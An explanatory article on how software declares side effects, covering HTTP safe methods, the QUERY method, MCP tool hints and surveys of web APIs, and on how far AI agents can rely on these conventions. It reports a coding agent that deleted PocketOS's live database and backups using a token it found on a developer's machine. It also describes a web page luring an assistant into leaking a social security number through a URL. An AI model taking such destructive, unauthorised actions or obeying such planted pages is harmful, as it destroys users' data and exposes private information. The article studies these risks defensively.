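# Conventions for declaring side effects in software, and how far AI agents can rely on them

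## What a side effect is, and why an agent must judge it in advance

In software, a side effect is a lasting change that an operation makes outside the result it returns, such as altering a record, sending a message or making a payment. Programmers have developed several conventions for declaring side effects, so that users of an operation can know about them before running it. They wrote most of these declarations for other programmers and for programs such as browsers and compilers. AI agents now depend on them too, often in the middle of a task with nobody watching.

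Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to an invoicing service that the agent has never used. The service offers four operations: list invoices, send a reminder, archive an invoice, and delete an invoice. Someone in accounts asks the agent to tidy up the old invoices. Before it calls any operation, the agent needs to estimate how each one would affect the company's records and customers.

An *agent* is a language model that calls software tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next call. A *tool* is any operation the agent can call, such as a web request, a function in a program or a command in a terminal. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tools as the main link between a model's reasoning and its actions, and its examples range from a calculator to a full desktop environment. *State* is whatever a system holds at a given moment that can affect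 what happens later, here the invoices, their status and the log of reminders. A call has a side effect if it leaves the state lastingly different from what it would have been without the call. State also includes things outside the computer, such as what a customer knows after reading a reminder.

Some writers define side effects more broadly. In the theory of programming languages, a function has a side effect even if it only changes a variable in memory. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, lists purchases, emails, deleted files, expanded permissions and web requests that carry private data, among others, and adds that even generating text may technically use up the user's time and money. The definition "lasting change" is narrower. It covers a leaked tax number, because somebody else now holds it, but hardly the cost of generating a few words.

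### What the caller can see

The agent sees the invoicing service's interface, not its code. The interface usually gives a name, a short description and a list of inputs for each operation. Archiving an invoice might also email the customer, and deleting one might only move it to a bin for thirty days, but the interface may include neither fact. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) write in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that, across a shared interface, "a client sees only what the interface carries". Sometimes the model is given even less. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has a declared effect, but by default the model received only names, descriptions and parameters. They had found with their first trained models that such declarations often never reach the model.

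An operation's name may not show whether its effects can be undone. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The data was hosted by a company called Railway. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab printed the agent's command, a single web request containing the operation name volumeDelete and the identifier of a storage volume. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately and customers could not reverse it. Railway did eventually recover the data, Tom's Hardware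 reported. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) later announced the 48-hour window for both routes. The operation's name stayed the same, so an agent going by the name alone could not have known that customers could now reverse the deletion.

The documentation was more informative. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway support thread about another lost volume, an employee quoted the relevant line: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." The PocketOS agent later wrote "I guessed instead of verifying", in a passage that the Freedom of the Press Foundation reproduced. A model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence of what caused it.

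The agent also had working credentials, an access token it had found on a developer's machine. But permission to call a tool does not establish that anyone can reverse a mistake made with it, which is the starting point of *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026).

Few people would keep using an agent that asked them before every call. Anthropic, in its constitution for its model Claude, counts both checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks and causing severe or irreversible harm in such tasks as faults. OpenAI adds that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything, in which case confirmation no longer protects anyone. Trial and error doesn't help either, at least for the calls that matter most, because an agent would learn that deletion is permanent only after it had deleted an invoice.

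The agent must therefore estimate side effects before it acts, and even a rough estimate can change what it does. When a user asks an agent to delete old promotional emails, OpenAI recommends offering to archive them instead, so that the user can recover them. For the old invoices, archiving may well be all that the accounts department wanted.

### Four questions about one call

The everyday word "safe" combines at least four questions about a call, but people tend to ask only whether the call is safe. In the rules of HTTP, the protocol of the web, the word has a narrow technical sense, which is that the client is not requesting any change. The table gives the answers to the four questions for the invoicing service, assuming that the service has an unarchive button, keeps no copy of deleted invoices and sends one email per reminder.

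| Operation | Does it change anything? | Do two calls have the same effect as one? | Can the company undo it? | Does it reach other people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List invoices | No | Yes | Nothing to undo | No |
| Send a reminder | Yes | No, the customer gets two emails | No | Yes |
| Archive an invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete an invoice | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Archiving and deleting differ only in whether they can be undone. Deleting and reminding are both permanent, but reminding is the only one of the four operations that is risky to repeat, and the only one that reaches a customer. Those two properties coincide here only because of which operations the table includes. Creating a draft invoice twice leaves two drafts, though no customer sees either. Publishing an invoice on a customer's account page reaches the customer, but publishing it again has no further effect.

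Whether a tool call changes anything can depend on its inputs as well as on the tool. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools, each with a draft label for how recoverable its effects are. One of the researchers then reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system, which proposed the read-only class for the browser_find tool. The system had missed an option that lets the caller name an output file, so a search can also write to disk.

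Repetition matters because networks fail. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that pays an invoice, but the acknowledgment gets lost, so the software sends the request again and the company pays twice. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same intended effect as doing it once. Paying an invoice is not idempotent without extra protection. Kovalenko and Redchych treat idempotence as independent of how serious the effect is. In their simulated tools, cancelling an order is idempotent and adding an item to a shopping cart isn't, although most people would worry more about the cancellation. An agent that took "you may repeat this" to mean "this is harmless" would badly misjudge deletion, which can be idempotent and still do serious harm.

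A change is *reversible* if someone can undo it afterwards at acceptable cost. Waghmare and Sufi set a stricter standard for what they call exact restoration, with three requirements:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the call.
2. The person or agent who acted can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
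3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log of the invoicing service might meet only the first requirement. When the earlier state can't be restored exactly, a second action, such as a refund, may still compensate for the first, though some difference remains. Authors disagree about whether compensation is enough to make an action reversible. A test prompt in *POLAR* (2026), which describes a system for blocking risky tool calls, defines an irreversible impact as one that nobody can undo *or* compensate, so a refundable payment would count as reversible under that definition. Waghmare and Sufi put restorable and compensable actions in different classes.

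An agent may also be able to compensate for one call but not for another made alongside it. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a travel budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings work as intended, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the money spent on it is lost.

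Restoring even a good backup can do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, another writer then added legitimate work, and restoring the saved copy erased that addition. Something similar happened with a database. Removing a table that the agent had created made the database look untouched, but it also deleted a row that somebody else had since added to the table. Any answer to whether the company can undo an action should therefore specify when, because an action that can be undone within a minute may no longer be reversible by the afternoon.

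These judgments are hard even without time pressure. Sufi reviewed 148 tools from the registry, mostly by approving ratings that the AI system had proposed. The resulting ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were stricter for 67, and were more lenient for six. The procedure was too informal to yield an error rate, and the paper does not present these figures as one. Some of the disagreement came from the definition itself, for instance over whether to count the chance that an outsider had noticed the change.

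A change most often becomes irreversible because other people have seen it or acted on it. Kovalenko and Redchych class sending an email as "destructive", their term for any change that nobody can undo, including one that reaches people or moves money. An emailed reminder isn't destructive in the more usual sense of removing or overwriting something, since it only adds a message to a mailbox, but nobody can undo the recipient's having read it. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it. The agent can still withdraw the offer, but that doesn't reverse what the supplier has already done.

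A call can also affect other people without changing any record. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that finds a web page promising to check a user's tax credit if the assistant opens an address containing the user's social security number. Opening the address is formally a read request, but it sends the number to a stranger, and restoring a backup cannot undo that disclosure.

### Priors and base rates

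An agent can estimate how likely a tool is to have a side effect before it has any experience of that tool. This estimate is called a *prior*. A sensible source for it is a *base rate*, which is how common something is in a group, for example the share of all tools that change state.

Waghmare and Sufi's registry, for example, covers 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard by which agents discover and call tools. It classifies 333 of the 536 tools (62.1%) as read-only. An agent that knew only that the invoicing service resembled these servers might therefore start with a probability of about 38% that a given operation changes something. The word "list" in the operation's name should then lower that estimate, and "delete" should raise it a lot. However, these are counts of draft labels, and nobody has measured what all the tools do in use.

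An agent's prior depends heavily on which group of tools it comes from. Trofimov and Novikov collected the declarations of 98,291 MCP tools without calling any of them, and 52.8% of the declarations marked the tool as read-only and also filled in the field for destructive changes. But a single publisher had supplied 45.0% of the tools, and among the rest the share was 26.0%. An agent that took its prior from the full collection would largely be learning that publisher's template.

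Even when a signal is usually right, an agent needs to know how often it is wrong, because one mistake in a hundred may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a duplicate reminder but unacceptable if it is the loss of every invoice.

### Custom, statement and check

Signals about side effects come in three strengths, and the difference lies in what stands behind them.

The weakest kind of convention is a custom that developers are expected to follow. Clicking an ordinary link on a web page sends a GET request, which by long-standing convention retrieves something without changing it. Browsers and search engines rely on this. But a website can still delete a record when someone opens a page, and the link to that page will look like any other. A developer can also break the custom without knowing it exists.

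An explicit statement is stronger, since the author has at least considered this particular operation. Akamai's *Delete a volume*, the cloud company's documentation for an operation much like Railway's, warns that deletion is destructive and "cannot be undone". A reader can act on that, but the author may be mistaken or lying, or the software may have changed since. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026), whose standard lets a server label its tools as read-only or destructive, warn that a server can claim a tool is read-only and delete your files anyway. They call the labels hints and tell developers to use an enforcement mechanism for anything that needs a guarantee.

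The strongest signal is a property that a machine checks. If a document on a shared drive is read-only for a particular user, the operating system stops that user from saving over it, whatever the program's author believed or promised. The invoicing company could similarly give the agent a login that cannot alter the invoice database. Any attempt to write to the database would then fail, so it would matter much less whether "list invoices" only listed invoices.

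It is easy to assume that a check covers more than it does. Making a document read-only, for example, doesn't stop someone from emailing it to others. It is also easy to mistake a convention for a check. Waghmare and Sufi warn against treating a database command as read-only because it begins with SELECT, the usual word for retrieving data, since such a command can call functions that do other things. A database provides an actual check if it refuses all writes while the command runs.

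## HTTP methods that promise not to change anything

If the invoicing service runs on the web, the agent calls it by sending HTTP requests. Each request starts with a *method*, a single word that gives its purpose, followed by the address of whatever the request concerns (the *resource*). The agent might send GET /invoices to see the invoices and DELETE /invoices/17 to remove number 17. Fielding and Reschke (2014), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, explain that a standard method ought to mean the same thing on every resource, although each resource can refuse methods it doesn't support. An agent that has never used the invoicing service can therefore tell these two requests apart before sending either.

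GET fetches the current contents of a resource. POST sends data for the resource to process by its own rules. PUT replaces the contents, and DELETE removes the resource. The server may keep a copy of the deleted data, so a client can't tell from the method alone whether the deletion can be undone. HEAD works like GET but returns only information about the contents, OPTIONS requests the ways a client may communicate with the resource, and TRACE requests an echo of the request. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are *safe*. GET matters most because it is the web's main way of retrieving information.

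### What "safe" covers

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding et al., 2022), also known as RFC 9110, is the current HTTP standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It defines a method as safe if its meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client "does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. Reasonable use of a safe method should also cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden on the server. An agent that fetched ten thousand pages a minute might cause such a burden while using only safe methods.

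The definition concerns what the client asks for, and it explicitly allows a server to do other things in response, even harmful ones. Fielding (2002) made the same distinction twenty years earlier on a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list, writing that HTTP requires the meaning of a GET to be safe but does not try to require that its results be safe.

Most servers, for example, add a line to an access log after every request. This is a side effect, and it can even bring the server down if the log fills its storage. The request still counts as safe because nobody who opens a page is asking for a log entry. Advertisements are a harder case because clicking on one often charges the advertiser's account. RFC 9110 treats this request as safe too, since the person clicking asked only to see a page. An agent that clicks on ads while comparing products could cost advertisers a fair amount.

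Several people have tried to say which side effects are tolerable. Holtman, writing on the HTTP mailing list in 1995, allowed a page to count its visitors but not to send mail, order products or subscribe anyone to a list. His test was whether the effect had an unexpected significance for the user or for others. In *URIs, Addressability, and the use of HTTP GET and POST*, a finding by the W3C's architecture group, Jacobs (2004) also accepts visitor counters, because being counted does not commit visitors to anything.

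The last hard case in RFC 9110 is an address such as "page?do=delete", where the parameter after the question mark selects an action. A GET request to this address uses a retrieval method to request a deletion. If the server carries out the deletion, the operation is an *undeclared write*, one that changes state although callers conventionally take it for a read. Under RFC 9110, the resource owner "MUST disable or disallow" the action when a request uses a safe method. Otherwise, any program that opens every link it finds, whether to check the links or to build a search index, will trigger deletions.

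To illustrate compliance, Jacobs describes a mailing list that asks new subscribers to confirm by email. In the correct design, the link in the email opens a page with a button, and pressing the button sends a POST that confirms the subscription. In the incorrect design, opening the link confirms the subscription, so a mail program that loads links in advance would subscribe its user without the user's knowledge, and the server would be at fault.

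### From "should never" to "MUST"

In HTTP/1.0, GET and HEAD "should never" have the significance of taking an action other than retrieval, according to the text reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*. The same encyclopedia shows that the first version of HTTP/1.1 kept that phrase. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol* (Fielding, 1999), the standard numbered RFC 2616, used "SHOULD NOT" instead, so the wording did not get steadily stricter.

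IETF documents give capitalized words such as "SHOULD NOT" fixed meanings. After Google's Web Accelerator began preloading links in password-protected applications, including "delete" links, Willison (2005) pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that "SHOULD NOT" permits exceptions when there is a valid reason. A developer whose site deleted records on a GET request could therefore argue that the site complied.

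In 2014, Fielding and Reschke removed most of that excuse by replacing the general "SHOULD NOT" with the definition of safety in use today and adding a duty to disable unsafe actions. They described the duty as a new requirement and explained that mismatches between an address and its method were a common reason systems failed to work together. They also defined OPTIONS and TRACE as safe. The 2022 standard keeps their wording almost unchanged.

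However, the strict rule covers fewer cases than the loose one did. It applies where the address selects an action and the resource's purpose is to perform that action. Suppose an online mailbox marks a message as read whenever someone opens it. The page exists to display the message, so the rule doesn't clearly forbid the change. But if an agent opens someone's messages to sort them, that person might miss an important one because it no longer appears as new. HTTP also doesn't check whether a server obeys the rule, even where the rule is clear. In the previous section's terms, the method is a statement backed by strong custom but not enforced.

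### Who answers for the damage

RFC 9110 bases the definition on the client's request in order to settle who is responsible for side effects. A client can choose the method, but it cannot know everything the request will set off. Under RFC 9110, if the server does something extra, the client did not request that behaviour and "cannot be held accountable for it". In a 2017 message to the HTTP working group's mailing list, Rose also read the passage as describing a judgment that the client makes alone.

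In 1996, a developer named Mike Meyer wrote that he routinely built applications for "a captive audience" in which repeating a GET had further effects. Fielding (1996) replied that Meyer was accepting personal responsibility for any resulting loss of property, whether it came from a user's misunderstanding or from normal automated processes. Fielding added that the section on safe methods "sounds like legalese precisely because it is legalese", and in his view it protects users whatever the developer intended. Jacobs extends the argument to contracts, saying that a website cannot bind people to terms and conditions by announcing that whoever follows a link accepts them, because anyone can publish another link to the same page without the announcement.

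This is of limited help to the person an agent acts for. Suppose the invoicing service deletes an invoice whenever someone opens /invoices/17?do=delete, and an agent opens that address while making an inventory for the accounts department. The service's developers are at fault, and the department has good grounds for complaint, but HTTP provides no way to restore the lost invoice or compensate the department for it.

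A company may have no one else to complain to, because many of the services its agents use are its own, built for the captive audience that Meyer had in mind. In those cases, the company is both at fault and the one that bears the loss.

The argument also applies less well to a language model than to a crawler, a program that collects pages for a search engine. A simple crawler follows an address without interpreting it, but an agent can read "do=delete" in the address or the label "Delete this invoice" on the link. If it opens the link anyway, its user can hardly claim that nobody requested a deletion. So an agent should read the whole address and treat a parameter that suggests a change as a reason to doubt that the request is safe.

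The rule that GET requests shouldn't change anything still has some predictive value. Site owners take the blame for any damage, and crawlers open enormous numbers of public links, so an owner will probably soon notice if a public page deletes something on a GET request. Pages behind a login get much less of this accidental testing. An agent with its user's credentials often works on those pages, so its developers shouldn't assume that GET requests are as safe there as on public pages.

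A request can also be safe in HTTP's sense and still disclose private data, as in OpenAI's example of the URL that carries a social security number to a stranger. RFC 9110 separately warns that sensitive data may not belong in a URL.

### Software that relies on the distinction

RFC 9110 gives crawlers and prefetching as the reason for having safe methods. Prefetching means loading a page before the user asks for it, so that it appears at once if they do. Neither practice would be tolerable if opening a link regularly changed something. The W3C's link checker, which Jacobs describes, requests even less by using HEAD, because it only needs to know whether a page exists.

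But modern crawlers also use unsafe methods. Google's send POST, and sometimes PUT, DELETE and PATCH (which alters part of a resource), according to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*. Under 1.5% of the crawlers' requests use one of the five methods other than GET and POST, and those requests come from scripts that the crawlers run to display a page. Google's index still depends on addresses that answer a GET.

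A cache stores earlier responses and can use them to answer later requests without contacting the server. If a GET request changed something and a cache answered a repeat of it, the second change would silently fail to happen. Nearly all caches store only responses to GET and HEAD.

The designers of the web did not entirely trust the rule themselves. Connolly (2004) pointed out that the 1999 standard forbade caches to treat a stored response as fresh if its address contained a question mark, unless the server had given an expiry time. The stated reason was that some applications used such addresses for operations with significant side effects. Allen (2002), writing from Microsoft, wanted to add a sentence advising systems not to rely on GET being safe, and cited as evidence that most crawlers skipped addresses with query strings. Jacobs explains that crawlers did this as a crude way to avoid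 endless loops of generated pages, so it is weaker evidence of distrust than Allen supposed.

Browsers also use the distinction for security. A site that keeps people logged in stores a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests. If the site sets the cookie's SameSite attribute to "Lax", the browser withholds the cookie from most requests that another website triggers, but still sends it when the user follows a link from that website, provided the method is safe. A site that deletes records on GET loses much of this protection, because a hostile page can cause a deletion by getting the user to follow a link. Jacobs described a similar attack in 2004, in which a link on an outside page activates something behind a company's firewall.

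### Reads sent by POST

The opposite problem is a request that changes nothing but looks as though it might. POST covers publishing a message and creating a record, but also any other processing that a resource offers, including a search. A POST request therefore lacks GET's promise not to change anything, but it doesn't declare a write.

Developers have good reasons for sending searches by POST. A GET request normally carries its search terms in the address, and *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) lists the problems this causes when there are many terms. RFC 9110 recommends that all software handle addresses of at least 8,000 bytes, but a request can pass through many systems whose limits the sender doesn't know. Some kinds of data take up far more room once encoded in an address. Addresses are also more likely than request bodies to end up in logs and bookmarks, which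 is a privacy problem if the search includes a patient's name. InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* reports that two widely used systems, the query language GraphQL and the search engine Elasticsearch, already send complex reads by POST.

Reschke and colleagues note that nobody can recognise a POST as a harmless query without specific knowledge of the server. If the invoicing service offered its search through POST, an agent that asked for confirmation before every POST would interrupt the accounts department with each search, while one that never asked would eventually send a customer an unwanted reminder.

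IETF participants discussed filling this gap with a QUERY method, or "safe POST", in December 1996 but did not reach consensus, according to Jacobs. In April 1998 the IETF published RFC 2310, which let a server add a Safe header to its response to show that the request was safe to repeat. Masinter recalled in 2002 that most of the proposed uses needed this information only after the request had been made. An agent deciding whether to make its first call, however, can't use a label that arrives with the response. Fielding had raised the same objection in 1996, saying that a client must know whether a method is safe before first using it and that notification in a response "would be too late".

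### The QUERY method

RFC 10008 (Reschke et al., IETF, June 2026) closes the gap with a new method, QUERY. A QUERY request carries its search terms in the body, as a POST does, but the method is safe by definition. The invoicing service could accept QUERY /invoices with a long list of customers, dates and amounts in the body, and the agent would know from the method name that it was requesting no change. It could also repeat the request after a lost connection. The RFC compares the three methods as follows.

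| Property | GET | QUERY | POST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | Yes | Potentially no |
| Idempotent | Yes | Yes | Potentially no |
| The query has its own address | Yes | Optional | No |
| The result has its own address | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| A cache may reuse the response | Yes | Yes | Only for later GET or HEAD requests |
| Request body | No defined meaning | Expected | Expected |

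The entry "potentially no" is more accurate than the common statement, which InfoQ repeats, that POST is neither safe nor idempotent. A particular POST request may be both, but the method doesn't indicate whether it is.

Giving a query its own address lets a client repeat it with a plain GET, or share it. To do this, the server may create a new resource while handling the QUERY, such as a stored copy of the results. The request remains safe because safety here concerns the resource that the client queried. Caching is harder than with GET because the cache must read the whole request body to tell whether two queries are the same. A server can use the Accept-Query response header to announce that it supports QUERY and which query formats it accepts.

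The example formats include SQL, the usual language for databases, which can delete data as well as retrieve it. The method name does not stop a client from putting a deletion in the body, or a poorly written server from executing it. A server that accepts SQL by QUERY still needs a read-only database connection, or some other check, to make the promise true.

Adoption of QUERY has only begun. InfoQ reports that it is the first new standard method since PATCH in 2010. Foojay (2026), a site for Java developers, says that the standard took eleven years from first draft to publication and that support was at an early stage in July 2026. Many servers and proxies can already forward a QUERY request unchanged, but the application that receives it also needs code to answer it. By September, according to InfoQ, developers had merged support into Rust's http library but were still tracking it for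 .NET, Axum, Quarkus and the testing tool Bruno. InfoQ expects real adoption to take years. Browsers add a small obstacle, because they must ask another site's permission before a page can send it a QUERY, which they need not do for a simple GET.

For now, an agent will still meet most long searches as POST requests and will have to look beyond the method to recognise them. Where a service offers QUERY, the method is better evidence that a request has no side effects than GET is. Hardly anyone will implement QUERY by accident, whereas a developer can make a page respond to GET without considering side effects.

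## How often web interfaces change data on a GET request

On Wednesday 4 May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a Windows program for faster browsing. By Friday, Hicks (2005) had reported in *Google's Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that it broke web applications. Gruber (2005) wrote that the program tried to prefetch the page behind every link on the user's screen.

One of the companies affected was 37signals. Customers of Backpack, its web application for keeping notes and lists, complained that their pages were disappearing. Jason Fried (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, explained that the accelerator was in effect clicking every link, including "delete this" and "cancel that". JavaScript confirmations such as "Are you sure you want to delete this?" gave no protection, because they run in the browser when a person clicks. The accelerator took the address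 from the page and requested it directly, so the server received an ordinary GET request. An agent that copies a link's address and requests it would also skip the confirmation.

Readers reported similar trouble under Fried's post. One had lost sales leads from a company database. Another couldn't stay logged in to a webmail account because the accelerator kept opening the sign-out link. A third pointed out that Google's own blogging service, Blogger, deleted comments through a plain link. But one developer tested some pages with delete links and lost nothing, and another suspected a different fault, in which the accelerator showed people pages from other users' accounts. All these reports come from the people affected, none of whom said how many records were lost.

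### Why the links had survived until then

A Google employee recalled on the blog ImperialViolet (2005) that an early wiki-like site had put a "Delete this page" link at the bottom of every page. Google's crawler followed the links and erased the site, and its owner wrote to Google to ask for it back. According to this account, developers learned to keep such links off public pages but went on using them behind logins.

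David Heinemeier Hansson, Fried's colleague, gave a similar explanation under Fried's post. He wrote that pages behind a login had been safe from crawlers, and that many developers had taken this as a good enough reason to depart from the HTTP standard. Crawlers had no password, but the accelerator worked inside the browser of someone who had already logged in, so it could reach every link that person could.

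An AI agent with its user's credentials is in the same position as the accelerator. It may reach more sites, because the accelerator skipped addresses that began with https, the encrypted form of HTTP. Most sites now use https, so an agent can't practically skip them.

### The dispute over blame

The HTTP standard of the time discouraged actions on GET but did not quite forbid them, and Willison at first thought that requiring a login justified an exception. He soon changed his mind, because hostile web pages could misuse a visitor's login to trigger these actions even before the accelerator existed. He still thought the standard allowed exceptions for developers who had weighed the matter carefully, but he doubted that anyone who had overlooked this attack had done so. He then learned that switching to POST doesn't stop the attack. POST keeps a prefetching program from deleting things by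 accident, but a site needs a separate defence against forged requests.

Bicking defended the developers in *Breaking the Web We Have*. HTML offered no way to write a link that sends a POST request, so a developer who wanted a "delete" link rather than a button had little choice but to use GET. Bicking argued that if a new program breaks things that used to work, the new program is at fault, whatever the standard permits.

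When the accelerator returned that October, he added in *Google at it again* (2005) that links with side effects were as old as the web and that many of the applications containing them no longer had maintainers. He also said he had seen no reasonable solution for mailboxes that mark a message as read when someone opens it. The new version of the accelerator skipped addresses with a question mark in them, so it would skip "page?do=delete" but not "/delete/17".

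Heinemeier Hansson changed his position the most. On 6 May, in *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall*, he compared the program to a faulty car. A day later, in *Google: Recall, Developers: Improve*, he conceded that POST was the better way to change data and said that Backpack had already switched to it. He promised that Rails, a toolkit for building web applications, would soon include a link that looked ordinary but sent a POST request. He still wanted Google to withdraw the accelerator, because other developers would need time to switch. One commenter replied that a small form with a button could send the request without any script, and that a dangerous action shouldn't look as inviting as a link.

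The critics had the better remedy, and 37signals adopted it within days. But Bicking's observation is more useful to an agent. An agent cannot predict from the standard what an old, neglected application will do when the agent opens a link. It needs to know how often real services break the rule, but the people in the dispute argued from examples.

### A survey of 45 interfaces

The most direct figure comes from *RESTful or RESTless* (Bülthoff and Maleshkova, 2019). In December 2013 and January 2014, one expert read the documentation of 45 web APIs, which let other programs use a website's data and functions. The sample included Twitter, Flickr, PayPal and GitHub. Most were included because developers often combined them with other services, and about a third were chosen at random or by other measures of popularity.

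Among the APIs that let a client update something, 58% used PUT or PATCH for updates, 30% used POST, and 12% used GET. The survey doesn't report how many such APIs there were, but the three percentages fit 19, 10 and 4 out of 33, and another percentage in the same passage also implies a total of 33. So probably four APIs used GET for updates, or about 9% of all 45 surveyed. Two more or two fewer would have changed the 12% to 18% or 6%.

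Because the expert worked from documentation, the survey mainly found updates that the providers had documented. An agent that read the same documentation could have avoided them. The survey would usually have missed undocumented changes on GET requests, so the true share may have been higher.

An agent also can't use the figure to estimate how likely a particular GET request is to change something. Suppose each of the 33 APIs had 30 GET operations, or 990 in all. If each of the four offending APIs had one GET operation that changed data, the rate would be 4 in 990, or 0.4%. If each had 15, it would be 60 in 990, or 6%. Both rates are consistent with the survey. Either average would describe hardly any individual API, since 29 would have no such operations and the other four would have all of them. An agent that finds one such operation in a service should therefore become much more suspicious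 of that service's other GET operations, but only slightly more suspicious of those in other services.

Bülthoff and Maleshkova also found that fourteen APIs let a client substitute one method for another, usually because some tools couldn't send the less common ones. In six of these, a parameter in the address named the method the client intended. Three treated the methods as interchangeable, so an agent couldn't infer anything from the method used in a request to them.

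### Automatic checks of interface descriptions

Later researchers automated the slow work of reading documentation. Many services publish an OpenAPI description, a file that lists each operation with its address, method, inputs and possible responses. In *RESTRuler*, Bogner, Kotstein and colleagues (2024) built a tool that checks these files against 14 design rules, and ran it on 2,331 public descriptions. The tool finished checking 2,300 of them and reported 169,061 violations.

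Very little of this total concerns side effects. Ten of the 14 rules are about how developers write addresses, such as whether they use underscores or plural nouns. The two most common violations, missing content types and missing entries for the error code that signals a login problem, together make up 43% of the total. Large files also inflate the average, which was 73.5 violations per file, while the median was 20.

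Under one relevant rule, GET and POST must not "tunnel" other methods, for example by using a GET request to delete something. To check this, RESTRuler uses a small machine-learning model, trained on 3,227 labelled examples, to predict the appropriate method from an operation's written summary. It reports a violation if the operation uses a different method. Tunnelling accounted for 0.26% of all violations, or about 440.

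The researchers checked 86 of the tunnelling reports by hand and found 58 correct, or 67%. If the rest were correct at the same rate, about 300 of the 440 would be real. But the count includes both GET and POST requests. Using POST instead of DELETE is poor design, but it hardly misleads an agent about safety, because POST requests are allowed to change data. So the number of GET operations that change data must be lower than the number of real tunnelling cases the tool found, perhaps much lower.

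However, the tool misses cases. Bogner and colleagues asked seven API specialists to write violations that would be hard to detect, and the tool found only six of their 13 tunnelling examples. In the other seven, the description didn't clearly reveal the real action, which appeared in the request body or in a parameter in the address, as in the "page?do=delete" pattern that caused so much trouble in 2005. The tool probably does better on ordinary violations, but nobody knows by how much.

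The hand-checked reports came from a random sample of 90 files, about 4% of the total, but included about a fifth of all the tunnelling reports. This suggests that tunnelling is concentrated in a few APIs, which is consistent with the four offenders in the older survey.

A second rule says that GET must be used to retrieve things, but RESTRuler checks only two formal points. It reports a GET operation if the description gives it a request body, or if the description lists neither a successful response nor a default one. A GET operation that deleted an invoice would pass if its description listed a successful response and no request body. In the hand-checked sample of 1,596 violations, only nine were of this rule, and six of those were correctly reported.

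This narrow check makes a more recent result look worse than it is. In *REST in Pieces*, Di Meglio, Pontillo and Starace (2025) ran RESTRuler on 40 web applications that third-year students at the University of Naples had built in spring 2024. The tool reported 201 violations of the GET rule, in 33 of the 40 projects (83%), and the paper lists this among its main findings as misuse of HTTP methods. This doesn't show that most of the applications changed data on GET, because the tool checked descriptions that other software had generated from the students' code. If that software left out the successful response, the tool would report a violation even if the operation changed no data.

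The tunnelling result is more relevant to the question. The tool reported 28 cases in four projects, or 10%, but it could easily have missed some because this check depends on written summaries, which a generated description may lack. The students had also attended lectures on good API design and knew that their grade would partly depend on it, so even an accurate rate for them might not apply to professional developers.

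### Traffic studies and the missing recent rate

Rodríguez, Baez and colleagues, in *REST APIs* (2016), analysed more than 78 gigabytes of HTTP traffic that Italy's biggest mobile internet provider had collected over one full day. They compared the traffic with 18 rules of thumb for good design, according to the summary in *Do RESTful API Design Rules Have an Impact on the Understandability of Web APIs?* (Bogner, Kotstein and Pfaff, 2023). Most of the APIs reached the third of four levels of maturity, at which a service uses different methods for different operations.

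That is mildly reassuring, since a service at this level at least tries to use the methods as the standard intends. But the level is a general grade, so a service could earn it and still have a few GET operations that change data. Traffic also doesn't show what happened inside the server. A GET request that returns an invoice looks the same whether or not the server also cancelled the next reminder.

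There seems to be no published rate from 2025 or 2026 for how often GET requests change data. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026) measures API design faults in production traffic, but from the client's side, where changes on the server are hard to see. For *Developer Perspectives on REST API Usability* (2026), Peldszus, Klatt and colleagues interviewed 16 industry experts, 11 of whom indicated that developers partly avoid or rarely use REST API design guidelines. The paper also reports that, in preliminary discussions, experts saw no improvement in API consistency since 2016. These are opinions about API design in general, so they don't show how often GET requests change data.

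The best direct figure is therefore still the one from the 45 APIs, which is almost thirteen years old. Some of those services have since closed, including the bookmarking site del.icio.us and the photo site Panoramio. Today's rate could be lower, since Rails and similar toolkits now make it easy to use the right method, but it could be higher among the internal services that companies are opening to their agents. Bogner and colleagues warn against generalising from public APIs to private ones, and the history of the delete links is some reason to expect private ones to be worse.

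### What each method of checking can detect

Suppose the invoicing service has two faulty GET operations. A request for /delete-invoice/17 deletes the invoice. A request for /invoices/17 displays the invoice but also marks it as settled, so the customer gets no more reminders. The table compares how well different kinds of checks would detect the two faults.

| Kind of check | /delete-invoice/17 | /invoices/17 |
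|---|---|---|
| Read the documentation | Yes, if it describes the operation correctly | Only if it mentions the change |
| Check the OpenAPI description automatically | Raises suspicion | Almost certainly not |
| Watch the traffic | Raises suspicion | No, unless a later response reveals the change |
| Read the server's code | Yes | Yes, if the reader follows everything the code calls |
| Run the operation and compare the records | Yes | Yes, if the test looks at the right record |

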